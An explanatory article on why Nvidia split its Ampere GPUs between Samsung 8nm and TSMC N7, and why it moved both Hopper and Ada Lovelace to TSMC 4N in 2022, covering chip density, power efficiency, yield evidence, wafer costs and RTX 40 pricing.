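# Nvidia's 2022 return from Samsung 8nm to TSMC 4N

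## How Nvidia came to split its chips between Samsung and TSMC

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs were first made for video games, and data centres now also use them to train and run AI models. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it pays foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. For most of its history, its main foundry has been Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

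In 2020 Nvidia split one generation of chips, Ampere, between two foundries. TSMC made the A100, the large chip for data centres, and Samsung made the chips for GeForce, Nvidia's line of gaming cards. In 2022 Nvidia chose TSMC to make both successors, Hopper for data centres and Ada Lovelace mainly for graphics. Both use 4N, a process TSMC adapted for Nvidia from its 5nm family. Nvidia has published the process and size of each chip but has disclosed much less about why it preferred one foundry to the other or what it paid, so information about those decisions comes largely from trade journalists and analysts.

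### What a foundry sells

A foundry builds many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. Each copy is called a die. Customers usually pay by the wafer, so the cost of a working chip depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and on the yield, the share of dies that work.

As a die gets larger, fewer fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them work. Allowing for waste at the round edge, a wafer holds roughly 480 dies of 132 mm² but only about 86 of 628 mm². Nvidia has had Samsung make chips of both sizes. Yield falls because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects land at random and the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, a value chosen only for illustration, 88% of the small dies and 53% of the large ones work. That leaves about 420 good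 small chips per wafer, or 46 good large ones.

Actual losses are smaller than that, because a designer can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The full A100 design, for example, has 128 processor blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 108 active. Some dies work but run too slowly or draw too much power for their intended product, which is called parametric loss.

Lithography also sets a hard limit on die size. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer one field at a time, and the largest field it can expose, the reticle limit, is about 858 mm². The A100 is 826 mm², within 4% of that limit, and The Next Platform (2020) called it "reticle-stretching".

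Foundries name each generation of their technology, or process node, after a length, such as 8nm, 7nm or 5nm. The names no longer correspond to any measured length on the chip, and each company picks its own. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's Ampere & Process Technology* describes a Samsung "11nm" process that was based on 14nm technology but used wiring layers from 10nm. Processes labeled "7nm" also differ between companies. TSMC's first, N7, used conventional deep-ultraviolet light, whereas Samsung planned to use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a much shorter wavelength and can print finer features in one pass.

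The number of transistors per square millimetre is a better guide, though it also depends on the chip's design. On N7 alone, Chips and Cheese collected figures ranging from 41.0 million per mm² for a gaming chip by AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics, to 66.7 million for AMD's data-centre chip. The data-centre chip runs at lower clock speeds, and its designers could pack it more tightly.

### From one small chip to the whole GeForce line

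Samsung had already made one minor chip in Nvidia's earlier Pascal generation. In October 2016 Nvidia launched the GTX 1050 and 1050 Ti, entry-level cards at $109 and $139. Their chip, GP107, had 3.3 billion transistors on 132 mm². According to bit-tech's *Nvidia announces GeForce GTX 1050 and GTX 1050 Ti*, Nvidia used Samsung's 14nm process for GP107 after using TSMC's 16nm for the earlier Pascal cards. The hardware site AnandTech, whose report survives in the forum thread *GP107 fabbed on 14nm Samsung*, considered this a very big deal and said Nvidia had last used a foundry other than TSMC for a GPU in 2003, when IBM helped make the GeForce FX. AnandTech also pointed out that each Pascal chip had only one supplier, with Samsung making GP107 and TSMC making the larger chips.

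TSMC made all of the next GeForce generation, Turing. In June 2019, the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported that Samsung would make Ampere on its 7nm EUV process. Yoo Eung-joon, who led Nvidia's Korean business, appeared to confirm this at a press conference in Seoul on 2 July. *Samsung will produce next-gen Nvidia GPUs on 7nm EUV process* (Tyson, 2019) quotes Yoo calling it "meaningful" that Nvidia's next GPU would use that process. OCAC News reported that TSMC's shares fell 2.61% the next day.

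Within days, Nvidia's head of operations, Debora Shoquist, called the recent reports incorrect in a statement reproduced in PC Perspective's *NVIDIA working with both Samsung and TSMC for Ampere* (2019). Shoquist said that the next-generation GPU would "continue to be produced at TSMC" and that Nvidia planned to use both foundries, but did not say which chips each foundry would make.

In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further, telling reporters in Suzhou that TSMC would get most of the orders for the next-generation 7nm GPU and Samsung a small part. *NVIDIA Next-Generation 7nm GPU* (Mujtaba, 2019) also reports that Huang credited TSMC's process technology with much of Nvidia's success. Observers naturally concluded that Samsung would again make the cheap chips, and Farooqui (2020) was still repeating a Taiwanese report to that effect as late as May 2020.

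The launches turned out differently. On 14 May 2020 Nvidia introduced the A100, made on TSMC's N7 process (Nvidia, 2020). On 1 September Huang presented the first three GeForce RTX 30 cards, the 3070, 3080 and 3090, all with chips made by Samsung. In *Nvidia confirms Samsung 8nm process for RTX 3090, RTX 3080*, James compared the announcement with Huang's earlier remark about a small subset of production.

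| Chip | Sold as | Process | Transistors | Die area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP107 (2016) | GTX 1050, 1050 Ti | Samsung 14nm | 3.3 billion | 132 mm² |
| GA100 (2020) | A100 | TSMC N7 | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² |
| GA102 (2020) | RTX 3080, RTX 3090, RTX A6000, A40 | Samsung 8N | 28.3 billion | 628.4 mm² |
| GA104 (2020) | RTX 3070 | Samsung 8N | 17.4 billion | 392 mm² |

Huang's statement may have been true, since it concerned 7nm orders. Ampere's only 7nm chip did go to TSMC, and the GeForce chips turned out to be 8nm. But the remark misled anyone who took it as a forecast of who would make the chips for Nvidia's next gaming cards. Nvidia must have been well into the GeForce designs by then, since preparing a large chip for a foundry's own design rules takes many months. Yoo's version was also misleading, as no Ampere chip used Samsung's 7nm process.

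The table also shows that only some of Nvidia's product lines returned to TSMC in 2022. GA102 went into gaming cards, the RTX A6000 for workstations and the A40, a smaller data-centre product. The previous GeForce cards used a 12nm TSMC process, so Nvidia did leave TSMC and come back for these lines. Its flagship data-centre chips stayed with TSMC throughout. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists three generations of them, the P100, V100 and A100, all on TSMC processes, and TSMC also made their 2022 successor, the H100.

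### What Samsung 8N was

Nvidia's whitepaper on GA102 calls the process "Samsung 8nm 8N NVIDIA Custom Process". It derives from Samsung's 10nm technology. Samsung (2017) announced in October of that year that 8LPP, its first 8nm process, was ready for production. Narrower spacing between the metal wires reduced area and power by up to 10% each compared with the 10nm process. Samsung expected the yield to stabilise quickly because much of the technology was already proven. Shilov (2017), in *Samsung's 8LPP Process Technology Qualified, Ready for Production*, identified 8LPP as Samsung's last leading-edge process to use only deep-ultraviolet light.

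8N descends from 8LPU, a later variant to which Samsung had added faster-switching transistors for high-performance chips. Critics called the result a renamed 10nm. Chips and Cheese thought this unfair, citing a Samsung engineer's description of 8nm as a deliberate stopgap between 10nm and 7nm for customers who did not want EUV. The site conceded that N7 was better for most uses, but argued that Samsung's 8nm was less than half a generation behind. As evidence, it compared two phone processors with nearly the same graphics unit, and the one made on Samsung's 8nm did more work per watt in a graphics benchmark than the one made on N7. A phone chip is small and runs at a few watts, whereas GA102 can draw 350 watts, so the comparison shows that the process was respectable but not how it behaved in a very large, very hot die.

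The gain from Nvidia's customisation is hard to establish. Bosnjak (2020), in *Samsung's old 8nm tech at the heart of NVIDIA's monstrous Ampere cards*, put it at about 10% in speed over earlier silicon on the same technology. Nvidia was still putting its most powerful gaming chips on a process that had been ready for three years, while Samsung was already offering 5nm.

### Why Samsung

Nvidia said it would use both foundries, but neither Shoquist's statement nor the GA102 whitepaper includes a reason for giving Samsung the GeForce line. Outsiders have suggested three reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

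Price was the first reason reported. In June 2019, Connatser's *Samsung Undercuts TSMC, to Fab Nvidia Ampere on Its 7nm Process* cited the trade publication EE Times for the claim that Samsung had "aggressively undercut" TSMC. The EE Times report, as quoted in RedGamingTech's *Nvidia Ampere Launches In 2020 Using 7nm EUV From Samsung*, was weaker than Connatser's headline suggests. It attributed the claim to one source and gave the example of a discount for start-ups on masks, the patterned plates that a foundry needs for each new design. The quoted passage concerned 7nm EUV, which Nvidia did not end up using for Ampere, and did not mention any offer to Nvidia.

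Better support came in December 2021 from *TSMC Wants To Make Intel Dependent On External Manufacturing*, by Dylan Patel of the semiconductor research newsletter SemiAnalysis. Patel (2021) wrote that Samsung generally undercut TSMC "by quite a bit", above all in cost per transistor, and that Nvidia got acceptable performance at much lower cost for all its Ampere gaming chips and for Orin, its automotive processor. Cost per transistor is the right measure here because it accounts for Samsung's less dense process. Samsung could fit fewer transistors on a wafer and still be cheaper per transistor if the wafer was cheap enough and enough of the dies worked. Patel gave no wafer prices, so this remains an analyst's judgement, but it is plausible because Samsung was trying to expand its foundry business and had good reason to give a large customer a discount.

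The idea that Nvidia chose Samsung for its capacity is also an inference, but it has more evidence. Connatser suggested in 2019 that Nvidia might get more supply from Samsung, since Apple and AMD were already competing for TSMC's 7nm output. Patel later wrote that Nvidia had secured "a lot more supply" than TSMC could have given it, and that this had fuelled its growth.

A DigiTimes report from about May 2020 suggests that the same shortage resulted from a mistake by Nvidia. According to the summary in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Underestimated AMD's Efficiency Gains from Tapping into TSMC 7nm*, Nvidia first committed to Samsung, then saw how much AMD had gained from N7 and turned back to TSMC, but found that AMD had taken a large share of the capacity. This account is second-hand. The report also predicted that Nvidia would move to TSMC's EUV processes, N7+ and N5, which was only half right. The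 A100 came out that same month on plain N7, though Nvidia did move to the 5nm family two years later.

The remaining explanation is bargaining power. According to the same DigiTimes report, Nvidia used its Samsung allocation as leverage in price talks with TSMC, with limited success because TSMC's lead at 7nm was by then so clear. Patel wrote that Nvidia and Qualcomm, the phone-chip designer, "consistently play Samsung and TSMC off each other", and that Nvidia had done it masterfully. Both accounts can be true, because a threat to leave may win little from TSMC on price and still leave Nvidia with cheap chips from Samsung. Nvidia made each chip at only one foundry and could not shift a finished design to the other, so it could use this leverage only when it planned a new chip.

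A later report suggests that Nvidia wanted more from Samsung than bargaining leverage. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO met with Samsung in 2018 to propose jointly-developed HBM* reports that Huang proposed a broad partnership in 2018, including foundry technology beyond 8nm, and that Samsung turned it down. If that is right, Nvidia was considering Samsung as a long-term alternative to TSMC before the press had heard of any discount.

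The bargaining account explains the A100 less well, because Nvidia did not make the two foundries compete for it. Patel notes that Nvidia worked closely with TSMC on dies near the reticle limit and on custom circuit libraries for its data-centre GPUs, and that it was by far TSMC's largest customer for the advanced packaging such chips need. Samsung would have had to match all of that on a chip whose failure would have hurt Nvidia most. In Patel's judgement, switching foundries for its gaming chips got Nvidia worse terms from TSMC, including a demand for payment in advance, than Apple, AMD and the phone-chip designer MediaTek, which had stayed loyal to TSMC at the leading edge.

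## What the 4N process gave Nvidia and why it left Samsung

Reports that Nvidia would move GeForce back to TSMC began within months of the RTX 30 launch. An early report about the existing cards, Guru3D's *NVIDIA allegedly moving Ampere to 7 nm TSMC in 2021*, cited DigiTimes as saying that TSMC had cut its 7nm prices and that Nvidia had booked a large amount of 7nm capacity for 2021, partly to spread the risk of poor yields. However, Samsung continued to make the RTX 30 chips.

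In January 2021, DigiTimes' *Nvidia, Qualcomm reportedly seeking TSMC support for next-generation manufacturing processes* cited industry sources who said both companies had already reached agreements with TSMC for capacity on its next processes. The story did not identify the chips. If the sources were right, Nvidia had arranged its return to TSMC less than five months after Huang presented the first Samsung-made RTX 30 cards, while those cards were still in short supply.

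By late 2021, TweakTown's *NVIDIA Ada Lovelace GPU* had reported a rumour that Nvidia first planned Ada Lovelace for Samsung's 5nm process, then moved it to TSMC's. Shilov's *Nvidia Taps TSMC's 5nm for RTX 40-Series GPU Architectures* had also cited a DigiTimes report that Hopper and Ada would both use TSMC's N5. Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia confirmed the move in two stages. Huang presented the H100 on 22 March 2022, in the GTC keynote that Nvidia (2022) had scheduled. Nvidia announced the RTX 40 series on 20 September, the date Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Grafikkarte Benchmarks und Spezifikationen* lists for the top card, the RTX 4090. The card went on sale in October at $1,599, as Video Games Chronicle's *Declining GPU prices are a thing ‘of the past’, says Nvidia CEO* had reported it would.

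### What 4N is

Nvidia (2022) called the process "TSMC 4N process customized for NVIDIA" in its technical description of the H100. The press release in PC Perspective's *NVIDIA’s Hopper Architecture Arrives with 80 Billion Transistor H100 GPU* (2022) has nearly the same wording. Other sources call it 5nm, 4nm or N4, and most of the confusion comes from TSMC's own naming.

TSMC sells its "4" processes as improved versions of its 5nm technology, so a chip made on one can be labeled with either number. In its business overview for 2021, TSMC introduced two of them, N4P and N4X, as enhancements of the N5 family for "next wave 5nm products", with 11% and 15% more performance than N5, respectively. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*, a database entry for the H100's chip, lists the process size as 5 nm and the process type as 4N.

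Sources also differ on which TSMC process 4N is based on. HWCooling's *Blackwell* describes it as N5 with custom modifications, while SemiAnalysis calls it a derivative of N4. The disagreement is small because N4 itself comes from N5, and Nvidia's descriptions of the process do not settle it. 4N cannot be N4P or N4X, because Nvidia was already showing H100 chips in March 2022. TSMC did not expect a customer to finish the first N4P design until the second half of that year, and it planned trial production of N4X for 2023.

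Nvidia has disclosed little about the customisation. In its Ada whitepaper, Nvidia wrote that its engineers worked closely with TSMC to optimise the process for GPUs and put high-speed transistors in the critical paths, the slowest chains of logic, which limit the clock speed of the whole chip. It gave no figure for the gain.

### How much denser the chips became

Nvidia publishes the transistor count and area of each large chip, so anyone can work out the density.

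| Chip | Process | Transistors | Die area | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TU102 (RTX 2080 Ti) | TSMC 12nm | 18.6 billion | 754 mm² | 24.7 |
| GA102 (RTX 3090 Ti) | Samsung 8N | 28.3 billion | 628.4 mm² | 45.0 |
| AD102 (RTX 4090) | TSMC 4N | 76.3 billion | 608.5 mm² | 125.4 |
| GA100 (A100) | TSMC N7 | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 65.6 |
| GH100 (H100) | TSMC 4N | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98.3 |

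The largest GeForce chip became 2.8 times as dense in the move from Samsung 8N to TSMC 4N, compared with 1.8 times in the previous move, from TSMC's 12nm to Samsung 8N. SemiAnalysis' *Ada Lovelace GPUs Shows How Desperate Nvidia Is*, published the week the RTX 40 series was announced, described the 4N increase as "closer to 2 process node shrinks" than one. The data-centre chip, which moved to 4N from N7, became only 1.5 times as dense.

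The process accounts for only part of the 2.8-fold increase in density, since AD102 is also 28% denser than GH100, which is made on the same process. Cache, the fast memory on the chip, packs tightly, and AD102 has a lot of it. But the full GH100 has a lot too, at 60 MB, so cache can explain only part of the difference between the two chips.

*Nvidia Ada Lovelace Leaked Specifications, Die Sizes, Architecture, Cost, And Performance Analysis* (SemiAnalysis, April 2022) estimated how large AD102 would have been on Samsung's 8nm process. It drew on excerpts that circulated online after hackers stole design data from Nvidia in February 2022. The estimate combined GA102's building blocks, at their 8nm size, in AD102's configuration. The resulting chip would have measured about 1,630 mm², or 1.9 times the reticle limit, so it could not have been a single die.

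That figure exaggerates the effect of the process, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. GA102 stores its 6 MB of second-level cache in 48 slices of 128 KB, and extending that layout to 96 MB wastes space. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia would switch to 2 MB slices, and wrote that moving to TSMC alone would not have shrunk the old blocks to a reasonable size. It estimated that the real AD102, with the new cache layout, would measure 611 mm², within half a percent of the figure Nvidia later published, although it called its shrink factors "somewhat arbitrary".

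A rougher calculation leaves out the cache. AD102 has 144 processor blocks and GA102 has 84. If we assume for illustration that those blocks take up half of GA102, adding 60 more of the same size would bring the die to about 853 mm². That is just under the reticle limit, without any added cache or improvements to the blocks, so Nvidia could not have built AD102 as designed on 8N.

### Speed and power

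The RTX 3090 Ti, the fastest card with a Samsung-made chip, is a good baseline for the RTX 4090 because both have a 450-watt power limit and 24 GB of the same type of memory, running at the same speed. The RTX 4090 has 52% more active cores, and its boost clock, the speed it is rated to reach under load, is 35% higher, at 2.52 GHz compared with 1.86 GHz. Together, these increases roughly double the rated arithmetic speed, from 40 to 82.6 trillion operations a second.

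Twice the arithmetic needs roughly twice the data, but the memory delivers 1,008 GB per second on both cards. Nvidia made up the difference with more cache. The full AD102 has 96 MB of second-level cache, of which the RTX 4090 uses 72 MB, compared with 6 MB on GA102. AMD had already taken this approach, and SemiAnalysis cited figures for an AMD gaming chip with 96 MB of cache, which found the data it needed there 53% of the time at 4K resolution and 78% at 1080p. Each time the data is in cache, the chip saves some power by not reading external memory.

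Nvidia said that the RTX 4090 delivers over twice the performance of the RTX 3090 Ti at the same power. It also rated the L40 (Ada), a data-centre card, at twice the arithmetic speed of the older A40 (Ampere), with both cards limited to 300 watts.

Independent tests came out slightly lower. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Founders Edition Review* measured 84% more performance per watt than the RTX 3090 Ti, averaged over 12 games at 4K, and almost double at 1080p. Excluding one game, the German magazine GameStar (2022) measured 45 to 50% more speed at clearly lower power.

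One objection to these comparisons is that Nvidia had pushed the RTX 3090 Ti well past its most efficient setting. Igor's Lab's *Performance in FPS and percent* limited the card to about 300 watts and found it still faster than the fastest AMD card in the test. TechRadar's *Worried about energy bills?* reports averages over ten games of 107 frames per second at 465 watts and 96 at 313. The lower setting reduced speed by 10% but raised frames per watt by a third, so a good part of Ampere's high power draw came from Nvidia's choice of setting.

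But Nvidia pushed the RTX 4090 just as hard. In Tom's Hardware's *Improving Nvidia RTX 4090 Efficiency Through Power Limiting*, a 60% power limit also slowed the card by 10% and raised its frames per watt by a third. Since the two cards respond almost identically, tuning does not explain the gap between them. At the lowest setting, the RTX 4090 averaged 224 watts, and Tom's Hardware thought the card would probably still compete with an RTX 3090 Ti, though it did not test the two side by side.

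Nvidia credited 4N with giving the H100 higher clock speeds, better performance per watt and room for more processor blocks. It made a preliminary estimate that the H100's peak performance was about six times the A100's. In that estimate, 22% more active blocks and a clock speed about 1.3 times as high together give a factor of 1.6. The rest came from the design, which doubles the work each block does per cycle and adds a new 8-bit number format that doubles the rate again.

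### Was Samsung to blame for Ampere's power use?

In June 2021 Chips and Cheese argued that Nvidia's design contributed more to the RTX 30 cards' high power consumption than Samsung's process, which many people had blamed. It cited the phone processors described earlier, in which Samsung's 8nm was competitive with N7, and AMD's record on N7. AMD's Radeon VII, built on N7, averaged 1,775 MHz in games, slower than Nvidia's 16nm cards of 2016. After two more years of design work on the same process, AMD's chips ran at 2,300 MHz and above. N7 alone had not given AMD high clock speeds, and the company's advantage in 2020 owed a lot to its experience designing for that process.

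Chips and Cheese mainly suspected two of Nvidia's own choices, the GDDR6X memory on the top Ampere cards and the core design. GDDR6X signals with four voltage levels instead of the usual two. The RTX 3070 Ti is rated for 70 watts more than the RTX 3070, and the site considered the switch to GDDR6X the only real difference between them. The Ti also has a few more active cores, so the memory accounts for somewhat less than the full 70 watts. In the core design, Ampere doubled the number of floating-point units per block, but games could not easily keep them all busy.

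KitGuru's measurements lend this some support. The card closest to the RTX 4090 in efficiency at 4K was the RTX 3070, which has a smaller Samsung-made chip and ordinary GDDR6. The RTX 4090 was just over 50% more efficient than the RTX 3070 and 84% more efficient than the RTX 3090 Ti. The two older cards therefore differed by about a fifth, which the manufacturing process cannot explain because both chips were made on the same one.

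Ada weakens the argument that memory made Ampere inefficient, though, because the RTX 4090 has the same GDDR6X as the RTX 3090 Ti, at the same speed, and is still far more efficient. Its large cache must have helped by reducing memory traffic, so Chips and Cheese may have been right that Ampere's memory system was wasteful, but the memory chips themselves did not prevent a large improvement.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from 4N, because Nvidia changed the process and the design together. The RTX 5090 of 2025 has a new design, Blackwell, on the same 4N process, as HWCooling notes. When Notebookcheck compared it with the RTX 4090 at 450 watts, it was only 17% faster despite having 33% more cores. This modest gain in efficiency suggests that the process accounted for much of the improvement in 2022, but it is only a partial check because Blackwell did not repeat Ada's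 sixteenfold increase in cache. Nvidia's Maxwell chips, which Chips and Cheese discusses, also show that a new design can greatly improve speed and efficiency on the same process, in their case 28nm.

The complaint in 2020 was that Samsung 8N was worse than N7, the process AMD was using at the time. Ada's improvement doesn't show that this was true, even if most of it came from 4N, because 4N is from the following generation and almost any chip would have improved on it. To settle the dispute, Nvidia would have had to make the same gaming chip on both 8N and N7, and it never did.

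### The evidence on yields

The other common criticism of Samsung is that too few of its dies worked. In December 2020, DigiTimes cited industry sources who attributed the shortage of RTX 30 cards to unsatisfactory 8nm yields. A month later, it more cautiously attributed this explanation to "many market observers".

Nvidia described the shortage differently. TechPowerUp (2020) quoted Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, telling an investor conference that supply constraints extended beyond wafers and silicon to other components, including substrates, the bases that dies are mounted on. She expected demand to exceed supply for the rest of the quarter. She did not mention yield in the quoted remarks, but that proves little, since a finance chief has good reason not to criticise a supplier in public. Her remarks do show that other causes were enough to produce a shortage even if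 Samsung's yields were good.

The most specific yield comparison is from April 2022, when sources told SemiAnalysis that TSMC's N4 and Samsung's 8nm had similar rates of fatal defects and that N4 had slightly lower parametric losses. AD102 and GA102 are almost the same size, so at similar defect rates each foundry would lose about the same share of dies. SemiAnalysis added that the difference hardly mattered for GPUs, because Nvidia can sell nearly every die in some form.

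Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, and neither includes a number. They could both be true, because the accounts are 16 months apart and yields usually rise as a foundry gains experience with a chip. Samsung may have struggled with GA102 at launch and caught up later. On this evidence, poor yield may have worried Nvidia when it was planning Ada, but it is a weak explanation for the move as a whole.

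### Why Nvidia left

Nvidia has not publicly explained why GeForce left Samsung. The day after the H100 announcement, reporters asked Huang about using Intel as a foundry. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia in Talks to Use Intel as a Foundry to Manufacture Chips*, he describes a strategy of "diversity and redundancy at every single layer" and says that Nvidia had diversified its foundries, although it was then moving its new GPUs to TSMC alone. He mentioned Samsung only in passing, saying that Nvidia's partnerships with TSMC and Samsung had taken years to build, but praised TSMC at length for its ability to fit in with the operations of some 300 customers.

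Huang was more direct in September 2024, when he was asked about relying on TSMC for Hopper and Blackwell. According to Asia Business Daily's *Only Samsung Electronics Remains*, he called TSMC the best in the industry and praised its agility. A report carried by NBC Chicago adds the words "not by a small margin". This is the closest Huang comes to giving a reason for the switch, but he was speaking two years after it and about AI chips, and Samsung had never made Nvidia's flagship AI chips.

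The processes Samsung could have offered are better documented. Its first 5nm process, 5LPE, entered production in 2020. According to TechPowerUp, Samsung claimed that 5LPE fit a third more transistors into the same area than its 7nm process, and either ran 10% faster or used 20% less power. Samsung also planned a 4nm process, 4LPE, for about 2021. WikiChip Fuse's *Samsung 5 nm and 4 nm Update*, written before TSMC's N5 had reached volume production, estimated 4LPE's density at 137 MTr/mm². That estimate covers only tightly packed logic cells, so it can't be compared directly with AD102's 125 MTr/mm², which is an average over the whole chip, including parts that shrink poorly. WikiChip Fuse expected 4LPE's logic cells to be less dense than N5's.

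Samsung could therefore have given Nvidia a large improvement over 8N, though a smaller one than TSMC could. It would also have been a riskier choice. When the RTX 30 cards launched, Bosnjak noted that Samsung's 5nm was still said to have problems, and TechPowerUp mentioned earlier trouble with its yields. In January 2021, DigiTimes reported that the Snapdragon 888, Qualcomm's flagship phone chip and an early product of Samsung's 5nm, was overheating. It reported in the same article that Nvidia and Qualcomm were both signing up with TSMC. The phone chip's design may have caused the overheating, just as Ampere's design may have been responsible for its power use, but a customer choosing a foundry that month would have had to consider the problem. Nvidia would also have had to consider competition from AMD, which SemiAnalysis reported was using TSMC's N5 for its next gaming chips.

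Shilov also suggested a commercial reason, which was that Nvidia had failed to qualify for the largest allocation at either foundry because it split its orders. Patel, however, thought Samsung had given Nvidia more chips in 2020 than TSMC could have. The two accounts are compatible if TSMC's position later changed. In 2020 TSMC had little 7nm capacity to spare, but by early 2021, if DigiTimes was right, it had agreed to give Nvidia capacity on its next processes. Nvidia then had much less reason to accept a less dense process in return for supply.

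## What the move cost

Nvidia does not disclose what it pays for a wafer. The most useful public figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which reported in September 2022 that a TSMC N5 or N4 wafer cost more than 2.2 times as much as a Samsung 8nm wafer. SemiAnalysis attributed the figure to unnamed sources, so any calculation based on it is approximate.

Nvidia paid more per wafer, but its largest GeForce chip held 2.8 times as many transistors per unit of area. If the wafer price was 2.2 times as high, the cost per transistor fell by about a fifth (2.2 / 2.8 = 0.79). If the price ratio was well above 2.2, the saving was smaller.

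### The cost of each chip

A standard formula estimates the number of dies that fit on a wafer as πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The formula gives about 86 dies for GA102, at 628.4 mm², and 89 for AD102, at 608.5 mm². At 2.2 times the wafer price, each AD102 cost 2.2 × 86/89, or about 2.1 times as much as a GA102.

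The table repeats the calculation for smaller Ada chips. It ignores yield, and the area of AD106 is SemiAnalysis' estimate from before the launch.

| Ada chip | Ampere chip | Dies per wafer (Ada, Ampere) | Cost of Ada die relative to Ampere die |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD102 (608.5 mm²) | GA102 (628.4 mm²) | 89, 86 | 2.1 |
| AD103 (379 mm²) | GA102 | 152, 86 | 1.2 |
| AD104 (294.5 mm²) | GA104 (392 mm²) | 201, 147 | 1.6 |
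| AD104 | GA102 | 201, 86 | 0.9 |
| AD106 (about 203 mm²) | GA104 | 301, 147 | 1.1 |

These ratios help reconcile two statements by SemiAnalysis that seem to conflict. In April 2022, it wrote that Ada chips below AD102 would generally outperform Ampere at the same power, with a "decently lower cost to fabricate". In September, it wrote that die costs were "up massively". The September statement fits a comparison of chips at the same position in the range, such as AD102 and GA102, or AD104 and GA104. The April statement compares chips with similar performance, assuming that AD104 would replace GA102 and AD106 would replace GA104. By Nvidia's figures, which SemiAnalysis later reported, the first card announced with AD104 performed about as well as the RTX 3080 Ti, which uses GA102.

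The saving at equal performance is small, though. AD104 comes to 0.94 times the cost of GA102, and the two would cost the same if a TSMC wafer were 2.34 times the price of a Samsung one. AD106 comes to slightly more than GA104. Accounting for yield increases the saving, because smaller dies have higher yields. With the illustrative value used earlier, 0.1 defects per square centimetre on both processes, a flawless AD104 would cost about two-thirds as much as a flawless GA102. The real advantage was probably smaller, since Nvidia can sell most of its partly defective dies. SemiAnalysis also expected Ada cards to need cheaper cooling and power components for a given level of performance, which would add to the saving on the whole card.

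### RTX 40 prices

Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 at $1,599, the RTX 4080 with 16 GB of memory at $1,199, and a 12 GB version of the RTX 4080 at $899. According to Video Games Chronicle, the RTX 4090 cost 7% more than the RTX 3090 had at launch, and the 12 GB RTX 4080 cost 29% more than the RTX 3080.

Huang defended the prices in a press Q&A that week. He said that a 12-inch (300 mm) wafer was "a ton more expensive" than before, and that Moore's law could no longer deliver the same performance at half the cost every year and a half. Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch* reports that he also argued that buyers should compare cards at the same price, where he called Ada "monumentally better". He added that the model numbers were just a numbering system.

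The cost arithmetic supports the point about Moore's law, since two years after GA102 Nvidia could make a chip of similar performance for perhaps 6% less, before counting yield. But much of the increase in Nvidia's wafer costs came from its decision to move from an older Samsung process to one of TSMC's most advanced. Nvidia's suppliers were also raising prices, and the company reported in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to US regulators for the year to January 2023, that it had raised the prices of some products in response.

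The wafer price is a reasonable explanation for the RTX 4090's price increase over the RTX 3090. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on 4NP, a later version of 4N, costs $17,000. If a 4N wafer cost the same, and 2.2 times as much as a Samsung wafer, the RTX 4090's AD102 chip would cost about $190 before yield losses and the RTX 3090's GA102 about $90. The $100 difference happens to match the increase in the card's price. SemiAnalysis thought the increase was enough to maintain Nvidia's margins, because the memory, cooling and other board costs had stayed the same.

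The price of the $899 RTX 4080 is much harder to attribute to manufacturing costs. Its AD104 chip cost slightly less to make than the GA102 in the RTX 3080, yet the card's price was 29% higher. SemiAnalysis accepted that manufacturing costs had put Nvidia under pressure, but called the card's name deceptive and described the company as "desperate to maintain margins". After complaints about the name, Nvidia withdrew the card before it went on sale and released it in January 2023 as the RTX 4070 Ti, at $799.

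Unsold RTX 30 cards gave Nvidia another reason to keep prices high. By September 2022, the RTX 3090 Ti was selling for $999 or less, and cryptocurrency miners were selling used cards for even less. A cheap RTX 40 card would have made the unsold RTX 30 cards harder to sell. Nvidia (2022) said in August that it was working with its partners to "adjust channel prices and inventory", but it did not say that this affected RTX 40 prices.

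Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results* reports lower gaming margins than a year earlier for the quarter from November 2022 to January 2023, the first full quarter of RTX 40 sales. Discounts on older cards may have contributed to the decline, so it does not show the margin on the new ones.

The move also ended an advantage Nvidia had over AMD, which was paying TSMC's prices while Nvidia bought cheaper wafers from Samsung. SemiAnalysis estimated that with Ada, Nvidia might have higher costs than AMD for the same performance in conventional games, for the first time in nearly a decade. The estimate assumed that both companies paid similar wafer prices. AMD's new design moved the cache and memory controllers to small dies on TSMC's cheaper N6 process, whereas Nvidia put everything on one expensive die. SemiAnalysis initially expected AMD's share of the desktop graphics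 card market to rise to 30 to 35%, but cut this to 20 to 25% after seeing reviews of the RTX 4090 and learning more about AMD's performance.

### Paying for capacity in advance

During the chip shortage of 2021, Nvidia reserved much of its supply by contracting to buy future production. According to its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, it signed several long-term agreements in the quarter that ended on 31 October 2021. It paid $1.64 billion in advance that quarter and agreed to pay another $1.79 billion later. Including that $1.79 billion, its outstanding obligations to suppliers reached $6.90 billion, up from $2.57 billion a year earlier. Nvidia attributed the increase partly to the new agreements and partly to longer delivery times, which meant ordering further ahead.

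Several news sites described these sums as payments to TSMC for 5nm wafers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spends Big Money To Acquire TSMC’s 5nm Wafers*, citing the Chinese site MyDrivers, described the two advance payments this way. TweakTown reported that Nvidia would pay TSMC the full $6.9 billion for Ada wafers. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly spent $10 billion for a chunk of TSMC's 5nm manufacturing* later gave a higher figure.

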